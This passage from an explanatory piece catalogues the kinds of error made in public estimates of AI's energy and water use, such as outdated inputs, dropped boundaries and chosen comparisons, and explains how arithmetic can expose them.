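| Unstated boundary | Withdrawn water described as consumed (about 10 times) | Cooling water given as a query's whole water use (about 4 times) |
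| Chosen comparison | Data centres' water against a bare minimum of 20 litres a day | A query against an almond, or against a person's food |

Even careful work sometimes uses old figures. Aczel and colleagues give 0.42 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt, but their estimate for every web search using AI is based on the old 3 Wh figure, which OpenAI attributes to outdated assumptions. They get 15 TWh a year, when 0.42 Wh would give about 2 TWh.

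People can also drop a number's stated boundary when they repeat it, as when they cite the "five drops" Mukherjee wrote about but leave out Google's explanation that the figure covers only cooling.

The Washington Post's 0.14 kWh figure doesn't fit any of the five types, because nobody has publicly explained how the Post got that number from its source.

Arithmetic catches some types of error more easily than others. A unit error usually makes a number wrong by a factor of a thousand, so dividing by a population or multiplying by a year's queries makes it obvious. An outdated input or an omitted power plant changes the answer by a factor of three to ten, which is within the range of honest estimates, so you have to look up when the input was measured and what it included. A hand-picked comparison can be exactly right, so the only test is to try another one and see whether the impression changes.

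The table can't show which side makes more mistakes, because fewer people have looked for numbers that are too low. Masley and an OpenAI employee found two of the best-documented errors while looking for exaggerations.
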